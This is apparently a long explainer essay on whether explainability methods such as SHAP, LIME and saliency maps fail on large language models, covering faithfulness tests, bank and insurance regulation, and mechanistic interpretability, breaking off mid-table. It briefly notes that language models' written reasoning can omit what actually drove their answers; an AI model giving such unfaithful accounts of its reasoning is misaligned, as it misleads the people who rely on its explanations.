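# Did explainability get worse on generative models, or did the standard of proof rise?

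## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable AI (XAI), a research tradition prominent from about 2016, builds tools to give people reasons for a model's outputs. Its best-known tools are SHAP, LIME and saliency maps. Researchers developed them for models that assign a label or a score, such as a credit-scoring model or a network that sorts photographs by content, but their use spread well beyond research. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, cites a UK survey in which SHAP was among the methods financial firms used most.

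Many regulators and researchers now say that these explainability tools fail on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But as the models changed, researchers also changed the tests they expect an explanation to pass. A method that passed in 2017 and fails in 2026 may do worse on the new models, or it may have been just as weak in 2017, when fewer people checked.

### Scoring the inputs to a loan decision

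SHAP, LIME and saliency maps are all feature attribution methods, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output. They are also post-hoc explanations, applied after the fact to a model that wasn't built to be understandable.

In an invented example, a bank's model estimates that an average applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan. It estimates a 35% chance for an applicant with a low income and high debts. An attribution method divides the 25-point shortfall between income and debt.

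Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the average prediction, brings in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. In the simplest version, each feature stays at its average value until it is brought in. The size of each move can depend on the order. Suppose that bringing in debt first takes the prediction from 60% to 40%, and income then takes it to 35%. Bringing in income first takes it from 60% to 45%, and debt then takes it to 35%. Debt lowers the prediction by 20 points in the first order and 10 in the second, while income lowers it by 5 and 15. SHAP averages over the orders, so it attributes 15 points of the 25-point drop to debt and 10 to income. Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up feature scores, only this rule meets three conditions: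 the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never drops when its contribution to the model grows.

LIME, as described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of an input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME identifies sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

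Gradient saliency is older and takes much less computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by how much a tiny change in each one changes the score for a class. This takes one backward pass through the network. For the loan, the equivalent is how much a tiny change in debt or income changes the predicted chance of repayment.

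The three methods can disagree about the same applicant even when all of them are working correctly. If the model's prediction barely changes near this level of debt, the saliency score for debt is close to zero, while SHAP still gives debt 15 points. The methods measure different quantities, so a test that suits one may not be a fair test of another.

### Models that write

A generative model produces open-ended content instead of choosing a label or a score. A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software randomly draws one from the likely candidates. The model then runs again on the text with that token added, so each later token depends partly on what the model has already written. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers, as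 Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note.

A single round of generation is much like the loan case. The output is a probability, and LIME or SHAP can score the words of the prompt for their influence on it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines a local explanation in this way, with the prompt as input, the most probable next token as output, and an objective modelled on LIME's. To explain the whole reply, someone must first choose a number to represent it, which the method can then divide among the words of the prompt.

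Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the components inside a network that cause a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. One kind of result is a circuit, a small set of connected internal components that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. A common tool for taking the network apart is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once.

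An example from Sharkey and colleagues shows how much this differs from attribution. Researchers studied a small network that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). People might do such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. An attribution for the same network could have correctly shown that both numbers mattered to the answer, but it would not have explained how the network adds them.

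In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. Only the narrowest technical use requires a causal claim. The broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

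They also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance can't measure faithfulness, and neither can people's opinions, since anyone who could see that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

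Language models have made the distinction more pressing because they can write explanations of their own answers, usually fluent ones. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of a model whose explanation starts with 10 apples, takes away 3, adds 5 and gets 12. The working is correct, but a reader can't tell from the text whether the model did that arithmetic or matched the question to a pattern in its training data and wrote suitable working around the answer.

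Researchers usually test an explanation with an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal component that shows whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Causal faithfulness is faithfulness shown by intervention rather than by appearance or correlation. Whether an explanation passes depends on what the test requires, as the loan example shows. Changing the applicant's debt to the average while leaving the low income alone raises the prediction from 35% to 45%. That is 10 points, but SHAP gave debt 15. Changing only income to the average raises the prediction by 5 points, but SHAP gave income 10. Changing both raises it by 25 points, the sum of the two SHAP scores. For the same model, method and applicant, the explanation passes a test of whether debt matters more than income, but fails one that requires each score to be within 3 points of the effect of changing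 that feature alone.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. An attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions within that tolerance. The definition also requires validity. According to the paper, perturbation methods violate this condition because they replace a missing input with a stand-in that is unlike the data the model normally handles.

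### Three explanations of the breakdown

One explanation is that the methods work less well on generative models, partly because they require more computation. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) notes that methods such as SHAP, which repeatedly alter the input, need substantially more time and computing as models grow. Longer inputs also increase the computation. An exact SHAP calculation covers every combination of features, which comes to 1,024 for a loan form with ten fields and about 10 to the power of 30 for a prompt of 100 tokens, so in practice everyone uses approximations. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that the Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, does not carry over easily to language models, and that adapting it requires trade-offs. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) also notes that companies keep the internals of the most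 widely used models closed, which rules out many techniques.

Others hold that the standard rose. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models by the evidence they need. For example, if some internal activity goes along with a model's refusals of harmful requests, a researcher may say that refusal is detectable there. If replacing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the replacement has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither finding shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, and Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often describe weaker evidence in language that only stronger evidence would justify. Some recent work sets a still higher standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods, including SAEs,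 on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three criteria. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) puts XAI's "explanations" in quotation marks because they may fall short of genuine scientific explanation.

Complaints about a rising standard of proof predate chatbots. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in 2020 that researchers were treating faithfulness as all or nothing and then refuting one method after another by counterexample. They thought this was unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some input. They doubted that any method would meet such a standard soon, if ever. Faithfulness was already a concern in 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation must match the model's behaviour near the case in question. If the standard rose, people were demanding stronger proof that explanations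 met a requirement that already existed.

Another possibility is that the thing being explained changed, so old and new scores are not comparable. Schneider notes that a yes-or-no classifier outputs a single bit, while a generated text or image contains thousands or millions, and he treats each aspect of that output as a separate decision. For example, a reader might want to know why a generated letter is so curt, why it mentions a court case, or why it is in French.

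Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, reach a similar view from a different kind of post-hoc explanation, the counterfactual, which names a change to the input that would have changed the result. In their credit example, the applicant would have got the loan had it been $16,000 smaller. An offensive reply from a chatbot can't be explained so definitely, because running the same prompt again may produce an inoffensive one. The question therefore has to be about probabilities. Sharkey and colleagues describe a larger shift, from asking why a model made one decision to asking how it solves a general class of problems. SHAP was never meant to answer the second question, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that it got worse.

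### Separating the test from the model

A two-by-two comparison can show where the predictions of these accounts differ. A researcher would apply one explanation method to an older model and a generative one, then judge the results on each by a lenient test, such as whether the explanation looks reasonable to people, and a strict one, such as whether interventions change the output as the explanation predicts.

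If explainability methods work less well on generative models, their pass rate should be lower on those models than on older ones under the same test. If the standard of proof rose, the drop should come from the stricter test and appear on older models too, so methods that people trusted on credit scores and photographs should do badly there under that test.

If the thing to be explained changed, the two models' pass rates do not measure the same thing, and the comparison has to be adjusted before it can be interpreted. We should also expect most of the gap between the models to close when a language model does an older task, such as labelling a film review positive or negative, and to reopen when it writes freely. Goethals and colleagues offer a partial fix for free text, which is to pass the model's output to a classifier that scores one property, such as toxicity, and explain that score.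 The model and classifier together then behave much more like the older systems, but the explanation covers only the property that the classifier scores.

Here is the comparison with invented pass rates.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 30% |
| Generative model | 75% | 25% |

The stricter test accounts for 50 of the 55 points between the older model's lenient result of 80% and the generative model's strict result of 25%. Changing only the test lowers the older model's result from 80% to 30%, and then changing the model lowers it by another 5 points. The split is the same if the model changes first, with a drop from 80% to 75% for the model and then 50 points for the test. Someone who compares only the 80% and the 25% can't separate the two effects, and may well conclude mistakenly that explainability collapsed when generative models arrived.

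Real results may not divide so neatly. Suppose the older model had scored 70% on the strict test, with the other three figures as before. The stricter test would then lower the older model's score by 10 points and the generative model's by 50. Averaging over the two orders, as SHAP does with income and debt, would attribute 30 points to the test and 25 to the model. Those averages would hide the most important fact in the table, which is that the strict test lowers the generative model's score much more than the older model's.

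## How regulators and researchers came to describe a break

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote *Managing explanations* in September 2025 for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with financial supervisors. They conclude that existing explainability techniques have limitations when applied to complex models such as large language models (LLMs), but most of the evidence they cite for this predates ChatGPT.

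They list five limitations in a table. An explanation may not match the model's actual decision. It may change drastically after a small change in the input, or fail to hold for a wider set of cases. There is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading explanation can look plausible. They cite one work for each limitation, all from 2018 to 2022. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the table describes defects that SHAP, LIME and similar tools already had on older models.

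Their concerns about language models are partly different. The models have billions of parameters that interact in complicated ways, and the reasoning they write may look human without showing how they reached the answer. Banks also mostly get these models from outside companies and may never learn what data went into the training. That last problem comes from commercial secrecy, so no improvement to SHAP would solve it. It also extends beyond chatbots. In a 2024 UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because other companies had supplied the models.

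The rules already fit AI poorly before language models arrived. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Canada's 2023 draft guideline E-23 for a general requirement that firms be able to explain how a model arrived at an outcome. They write that deep neural networks would struggle to meet a strict reading of this requirement, because no one can conclusively trace an output back to combinations of inputs through several hidden layers and thousands of parameters. They give GPT models as a second example. On that strict reading, a modest deep network that scores loan applications would therefore fail along with a chatbot, while a linear regression would pass.

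Supervisors wanted to understand models long before XAI existed. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, objected to any "black box" credit model that a bank's own staff did not understand well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of national guidelines, issued between 2011 and 2023, and found that only a couple mention explainability by name, while the others leave it implicit in rules on documentation, validation and oversight. None of the provisions they describe requires a bank to check whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing an input. US guidance comes closest. It lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis when an outside company supplies the model, but this analysis tests how the model's output responds to changed inputs, not whether an explanation predicts that response.

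Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors relax the requirement by letting a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people in charge of it and be ready to switch it off. For models that calculate a bank's minimum capital, they suggest tighter limits, such as allowing them only for certain kinds of risk. These safeguards make the bank answerable for a decision without explaining it. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators created the apparent breakdown by demanding more proof.

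The proposal assumes a trade-off between explainability and performance. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) draws on interviews with twenty people in finance to argue that this is too simple, because firms also have to work within regulations, budgets and limits on a model's response time.

The same institute had sounded calmer nine months earlier. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) wrote that the risks of AI in finance are largely the ones authorities already deal with. They said poor explainability worsens an existing risk, that of relying on an unsuitable model. Prenio and Yong co-wrote both papers.

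### What the rules ask of an explanation

A rule can require explanations that are faithful, explanations that people can understand, or someone to be accountable, and a bank can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. A full printout of the model's calculations would be faithful, but the applicant couldn't use it. A letter that gives high debts as the reason is easy to understand, whether or not debt affected the decision. If a member of staff has to reconsider the refusal on appeal, the bank is accountable even if nobody can explain the model.

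The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed how banks manage these risks in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which has a separate section on generative AI. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, MAS found a general lack of established methods for explaining what generative models produce. It also noted that banks train a conventional model for a particular job, whereas a generative model may do many jobs, some of which have no readily available correct answers to test against. MAS was describing a lack of methods and a change in the task, not reporting an experiment in which SHAP did worse on generative models.

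MAS's next proposal was mostly about accountability. Rahmat Lim summarised the draft in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The draft covers oversight, risk management systems, controls over a model's life cycle, and the skills a firm needs to use AI. MAS took comments on it until the end of January 2026.

In a July 2025 paper that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors still suggested that insurers might deploy complex AI only together with older tools such as Shapley values or LIME. It warned about the tools' limitations and advised insurers to consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. If neither option gives enough explainability, insurers can add human oversight and other safeguards.

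The association's example of a SHAP explanation shows what can go wrong when intelligibility comes first. The customer reads that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This is easy to understand, but a customer could reasonably take it to mean that a clean driving record would cut the premium by 40%. SHAP values don't imply that, as the loan example showed.

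The Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to requiring faithfulness in its ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. A plausible account of how such systems generally work would not qualify. But the court also required the explanation to be concise and intelligible, and held that neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet that requirement. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

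That suggestion is a causal claim that anyone with access to the system can test. If the company tells the customer that a higher income would have led to approval, a tester can enter the higher income and check the result. The ruling therefore calls for some causal faithfulness about how inputs affect the result. It does not call for an account of the components inside the model, so a correct counterfactual explanation might be enough.

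US credit law also requires lenders to give reasons for a decision, but not to explain how a model weighed and combined all its inputs. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) distinguishes five things that people might want explained: the process (including what humans did), the model's design, its data, its inner workings, and the main factors behind a decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a rejected applicant the right to the specific reasons for the refusal, which in Debevoise's terms are the main factors.

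The Debevoise lawyers add that people can't meet that higher standard either. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy counted against an applicant, and a law firm's interviewers may disagree about why the firm made a student an offer. The Debevoise lawyers conclude that most decisions made with generative AI can already be explained about as well as we expect of human decisions.

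This is a good argument against demanding a circuit diagram with every loan refusal, but a weaker defence of the explanations themselves. In one of the lawyers' examples, an AI tool scores résumés and can name the two factors that weighed most heavily in the score. The lawyers assume the tool can do this, but a faithfulness test is meant to check whether it names the right factors. They also warn that an LLM's account of its own answer almost certainly won't be accurate, so a company would need another way to find the factors. SHAP and LIME are meant to provide one, and even the modest legal standard depends on their getting the main factors right.

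The lawyers also contrast LLMs with algorithms whose every step a reviewer can trace. This comparison leaves out the image classifiers and deep credit models for which researchers built much of XAI, so it makes AI look as if it became opaque only when LLMs arrived.

Several rules that might have changed the standard have not yet taken effect. Canada's supervisor published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, but it applies only from May 2027. According to WitnessAI's *Explainable AI in finance*, a software vendor's guide for 2026, existing model-risk frameworks don't cover generative AI and AI agents, and requests for information on how to govern them are expected. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's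 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Researchers who say the old tools cannot cope

Some researchers argue much more strongly than the regulators do that there was a break. In *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Wu and Yiu compare current methods with six regulatory frameworks. They conclude that post-hoc explanations fail systematically on LLMs and call the current situation "regulatory compliance theater".

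They give three technical grounds. Exact SHAP takes too much computation to run on a prompt token by token, LIME can rank the same features differently between runs on the same input, and the reasoning that models write out often omits what influenced the answer. Only the third is specific to models that write. Exact SHAP takes a lot of computation on any model with many inputs, though long prompts make the problem far worse. LIME is unstable because it relies on randomly altered copies of the input, which it also uses for classifiers, and one of the works in the regulators' table described the instability of such methods in 2018. Older classifiers did not produce written reasoning, so its failures show that a new kind of explanation is unreliable and are not evidence that an older kind got worse.

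The figures Guo and colleagues use to show what is at stake aren't specific to LLMs either. They note that 72% of UK financial firms use AI and that Americans owe more than $5 trillion in consumer credit, for which lenders must explain refusals. At the end of 2024, Crisanto and colleagues found relatively few uses of generative AI in high-risk or customer-facing work, though there are probably more now.

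Guo and colleagues want either fundamental advances in explaining LLMs or limits on deploying them, while Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes let a bank use a model that falls short on explainability. Whether current methods "cannot satisfy" the law therefore depends partly on how strictly supervisors read it. Under the strict reading that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe, the same methods had already failed on ordinary deep networks.

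Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, trace the compliance problem to measurement. They argue that explanations have no ground truth and that the existing metrics are fragmented, subjective and easy to manipulate. If they are right, a bank using any kind of model would have trouble showing that its explanations were good, even if they were.

*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a literature review by researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, makes the broader claim that methods designed for classification often fail to carry over to generative systems. But this claim appears in the background section, before the researchers analyse any articles, as motivation for the review. They found 261 articles and analysed 63, made up of 18 reviews and 45 primary studies. Their main findings are that the field is fragmented and lacks standard ways to evaluate explanations,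 and that its methods are often resource-intensive and hard to generalise.

They give four reasons why the older methods should work poorly on generative models. These models use abstract internal representations, they produce output in many random steps, their behaviour is spread across many components, and outside material such as retrieved documents can affect the result. The first and third reasons also apply to deep image classifiers, while the second and fourth are more distinctive, at least for systems that sample their output or use outside material.

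The reviewers also say that an explanation of a generative system should account for the range of outputs it could plausibly produce, not just one of them. In their view, the question has shifted from which features caused a decision to which probabilities and internal factors shaped the output. This is mostly evidence that the thing to be explained changed. Kumarage and Saarela, from the same faculty, also surveyed reviews of the field and wrote that generative models are becoming harder to interpret as they grow more complex.

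### A name coined against saliency maps

In one part of AI research, the break came before chatbots and concerned image classifiers. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which other researchers had been criticising in print since 2016. Saliency was then the dominant way to interpret image models, so circuits were a new direction in that field.

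The idea that saliency maps gave way to circuits fits image research much better than language research. Language researchers occasionally borrowed saliency methods, but they mostly studied models' internal representations, neurons and attention patterns (which show how much weight a model gives to other words as it processes each one). They had been publishing such work since at least 2016, some of it using causal interventions, and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. When Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, language researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

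Many of the newcomers had not worked on language before. Many joined because they were concerned that AI might threaten human existence, and until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Established researchers complained that they were reinventing known methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A student who learned from one of these could easily think that serious work on language models began then.

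The history has also become garbled in retelling. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same two communities but traces the language community to mechanistic work on vision, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe date that community's first studies to four years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. The technical boundary has blurred too, because mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that the name was meant to exclude.

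In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to draw the boundary by defining a mechanistic explanation as one that meets four conditions. First, it must be about the network itself, not the software around it. Second, it must refer to things that really exist in the network. Their example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because "the aether" pushed a bottle into it, which describes causes but relies on something that doesn't exist. Third, it must trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten names something real but gives no steps. Fourth, evidence must be able to prove it wrong.

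They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activity, layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies 12 by 15 by adding 120 and 60. Explaining this as adding up fifteen twelves would be behaviourally faithful, because repeated addition gives the right answer for these and any other pair of numbers, but it would be wrong about how the network works.

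SHAP and LIME can't pass the second test because they don't describe any intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore place them in a separate category, post-hoc interpretability, whose explanations, they say, seem to correlate with a model's behaviour and are sometimes just-so stories. This slightly understates the older methods, which do more than look for correlations because they change the input and record what the model does. But even if SHAP and LIME perfectly predicted how changes to the input affect the output, they would not be mechanistic under this definition, so excluding them doesn't depend on any new test result.

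Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they don't mean the definition as a value judgement, and that other kinds of interpretability may be useful. They just don't want different kinds to be called by the same name. Their first condition also bears on the Jyväskylä reviewers' point about randomness. The network is deterministic for a given input, and only the software around it draws at random. So a researcher can explain the next-token probabilities without explaining which token was drawn, though a user who wants to know why the chatbot gave a particular reply may find this unsatisfying.

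Saphra and Wiegreffe describe proposals for an even narrower definition, which would require a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Induction heads, one of the best-known mechanistic findings, would fall short, as would most early mechanistic work. These components help a model continue a repeated sequence such as "ABABA" by finding an earlier "A" and identifying what followed it. They explain part of the path, but not how the model recognises the pattern or turns the result into a prediction.

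### Critics who see one long disappointment

In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the idea that mechanistic methods succeeded where saliency maps failed. They describe a single series of methods from 2015 to 2025 that each raised hopes and then disappointed: feature visualisation (finding images that strongly activate a neuron), saliency maps, studies of individual neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders. In one case, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding components that helped a 70-billion-parameter model with one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse.

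The continuity depends on where Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the boundary. They count saliency maps as part of the mechanistic programme, although Olah coined the name to set circuits apart from them. They also promote an alternative, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and which they describe using in their own work. The newsletter and website editions of their essay differ on the news that prompted it. The newsletter edition says that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, while the website edition says only that DeepMind researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders.

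Their main theoretical argument does not depend on generative AI. They point out that a large model fills terabytes, while a person can follow perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built something far simpler. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who raised a similar objection in 2018 to explaining a classifier that recognises pedestrians. If simple rules could do the job, he said, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

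Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture instead that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn, given the right explanation, and they accept that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if this is false. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it probably is false for the most capable models, because the rare cases that a short explanation leaves out are often the dangerous ones. The dispute is partly about precision. A short explanation might help someone monitor or steer a model without being precise enough to guarantee its safety, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose.

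Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, also criticise old and new techniques together, from feature attributions to sparse autoencoders. They object that people generate explanations and then discard them without doing anything differently. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful. He acknowledges that people in the field are used to scepticism and outright dismissal, but says the field's success stories are multiplying fast.

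### Who cites whom

Regulators and researchers read each other's work. Guo and colleagues include the BIS and MAS among their six regulatory frameworks. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the drawbacks of opaque models, he mentions decisions that the law requires to be explainable. On the regulatory side, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 work, co-written by Olah, on tracing the steps inside one of its language models.

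The regulators' table of limitations cites Cynthia Rudin's 2019 criticism of post-hoc explanation and a 2020 study, co-written by Himabindu Lakkaraju, of misleading explanations. Rudin and Lakkaraju also co-wrote the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues. So the regulators' doubts about SHAP and LIME came at least partly from people who were criticising explanations of classifiers before ChatGPT and who now criticise newer methods too.

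We can't tell from citations whether any of this writing persuaded people that explainability had broken down. Bank staff may have tried attribution tools on a chatbot, found the results useless and reached that conclusion on their own. Or the success of ChatGPT could have prompted both the new documents and the new doubts. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to ask the people who check banks' models when they lost confidence in the tools, and on which models.

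The regulators did not take their standard from mechanistic interpretability, at least in the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. They present Anthropic's tracing method as a partial view of one model, and they list mechanistic techniques in a footnote as one of four categories of methods for explaining generative AI. For opaque models, they advise combining several explanation methods, because a single one may not give a bank enough information.

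## What counted as evidence for an explanation, from 2016 to 2026

By 2016 researchers were already asking for explanations to be causally faithful and proposing ways to test them, though many of them then published explanations without running any such test. Because this expectation already existed, a rising standard is less likely to account for most of the apparent breakdown of SHAP, LIME and saliency maps.

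Ribeiro and colleagues built the requirement into LIME. They called "local fidelity" an essential criterion, and LIME looks for the simple explanation with the lowest total error over all the altered copies of the input. Each copy adds this amount to the total:

closeness to the original × (model's output − explanation's prediction)²

Suppose one copy of a film review leaves out the word "superb". The model's probability that the review is positive falls to 60%, while LIME's linear model predicts 65%. The error of 0.05, squared, adds 0.0025 to the total, or less if the copy is far from the original. Every altered copy is an intervention, so the formula measures causal faithfulness for changes near the input. But LIME computes the error on the same copies it used to fit the linear model, so a low error is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new copy.

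In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" to classify one post. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who judged explanations by their plausibility would have rejected this one, even though it revealed that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

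### Destroying the important pixels first

A heatmap colours each part of an image by its importance to the classifier. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked how to tell a good heatmap from a bad one without relying on human judgement. They pointed out that the parts that matter to the classifier need not match human intuition or even fall on the object in the picture.

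Their test is a form of pixel-flipping. The tester divides the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranks them by the heatmap, and replaces the top-ranked square with random noise. The tester then records the classifier's score for the original class, replaces the next square, and continues for 100 squares, or about 16% of the image. If the heatmap has found what the classifier relies on, the score should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues summarised the result as the average fall over all the steps, counting the untouched image as step 0. They called this the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

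AOPC = sum of (original score − score after *k* squares), for *k* from 0 to *L*, divided by (*L* + 1)

In an invented example with three squares, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2. The falls from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC, which is their average, is 0.425. If the tester destroys squares in a random order and the score goes from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, the AOPC is only about 0.09. Samek and colleagues used a random order like this as a baseline. They ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and on one collection gradient saliency did worse than the random order.

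The name comes from earlier work on small images of handwritten digits, in which researchers inverted pixels that were almost purely black or white. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) notes that colour photographs raise harder questions, such as how many pixels to change, how to group them and what to replace them with.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) called their two versions of the test "causal metrics". The deletion metric removes the most important pixels first and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so a lower score is better. The insertion metric starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

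Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that human evaluation was then the predominant way to assess explanations. Researchers often checked whether a heatmap fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. But a classifier may recognise a car partly from the road beneath it, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score badly. Petsiuk and colleagues concluded that comparing an explanation with human annotations can't show whether it gives the true cause of a decision.

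They also found that the choice of replacement pixels affects the result. If a tester pastes an oval patch of the image onto a blank canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, which reduces this problem. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail in a small blurred region from its surroundings. By 2021 the insertion and deletion metrics were in common use. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) used them to compare LIME, RISE and other methods on 100 images from each of three collections.

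These tests are causal but fairly easy to pass, because they use only the order of the scores. In the loan example, SHAP gave debt 15 points and income 10. A deletion test would check that debt ranks above income, so it would give the same result if SHAP had given debt 24 points and income 1.

### ERASER's two scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned tests of this kind into a public benchmark for models that classify text or answer questions about it. It combines seven datasets, including film reviews, claims to check against Wikipedia, and reports of clinical trials. In each dataset, people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer.

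One group of ERASER's metrics measures how well an explanation agrees with those human markings, which is a test of plausibility. Two others, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measure faithfulness. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation selects. Then:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

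sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the tester removes the selected words, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those words. Despite the name, a low score is good because it means the selected words were enough.

Suppose a model gives the sentence "A moving film with superb acting" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The table shows the scores of three possible explanations, using invented probabilities.

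| Selected words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
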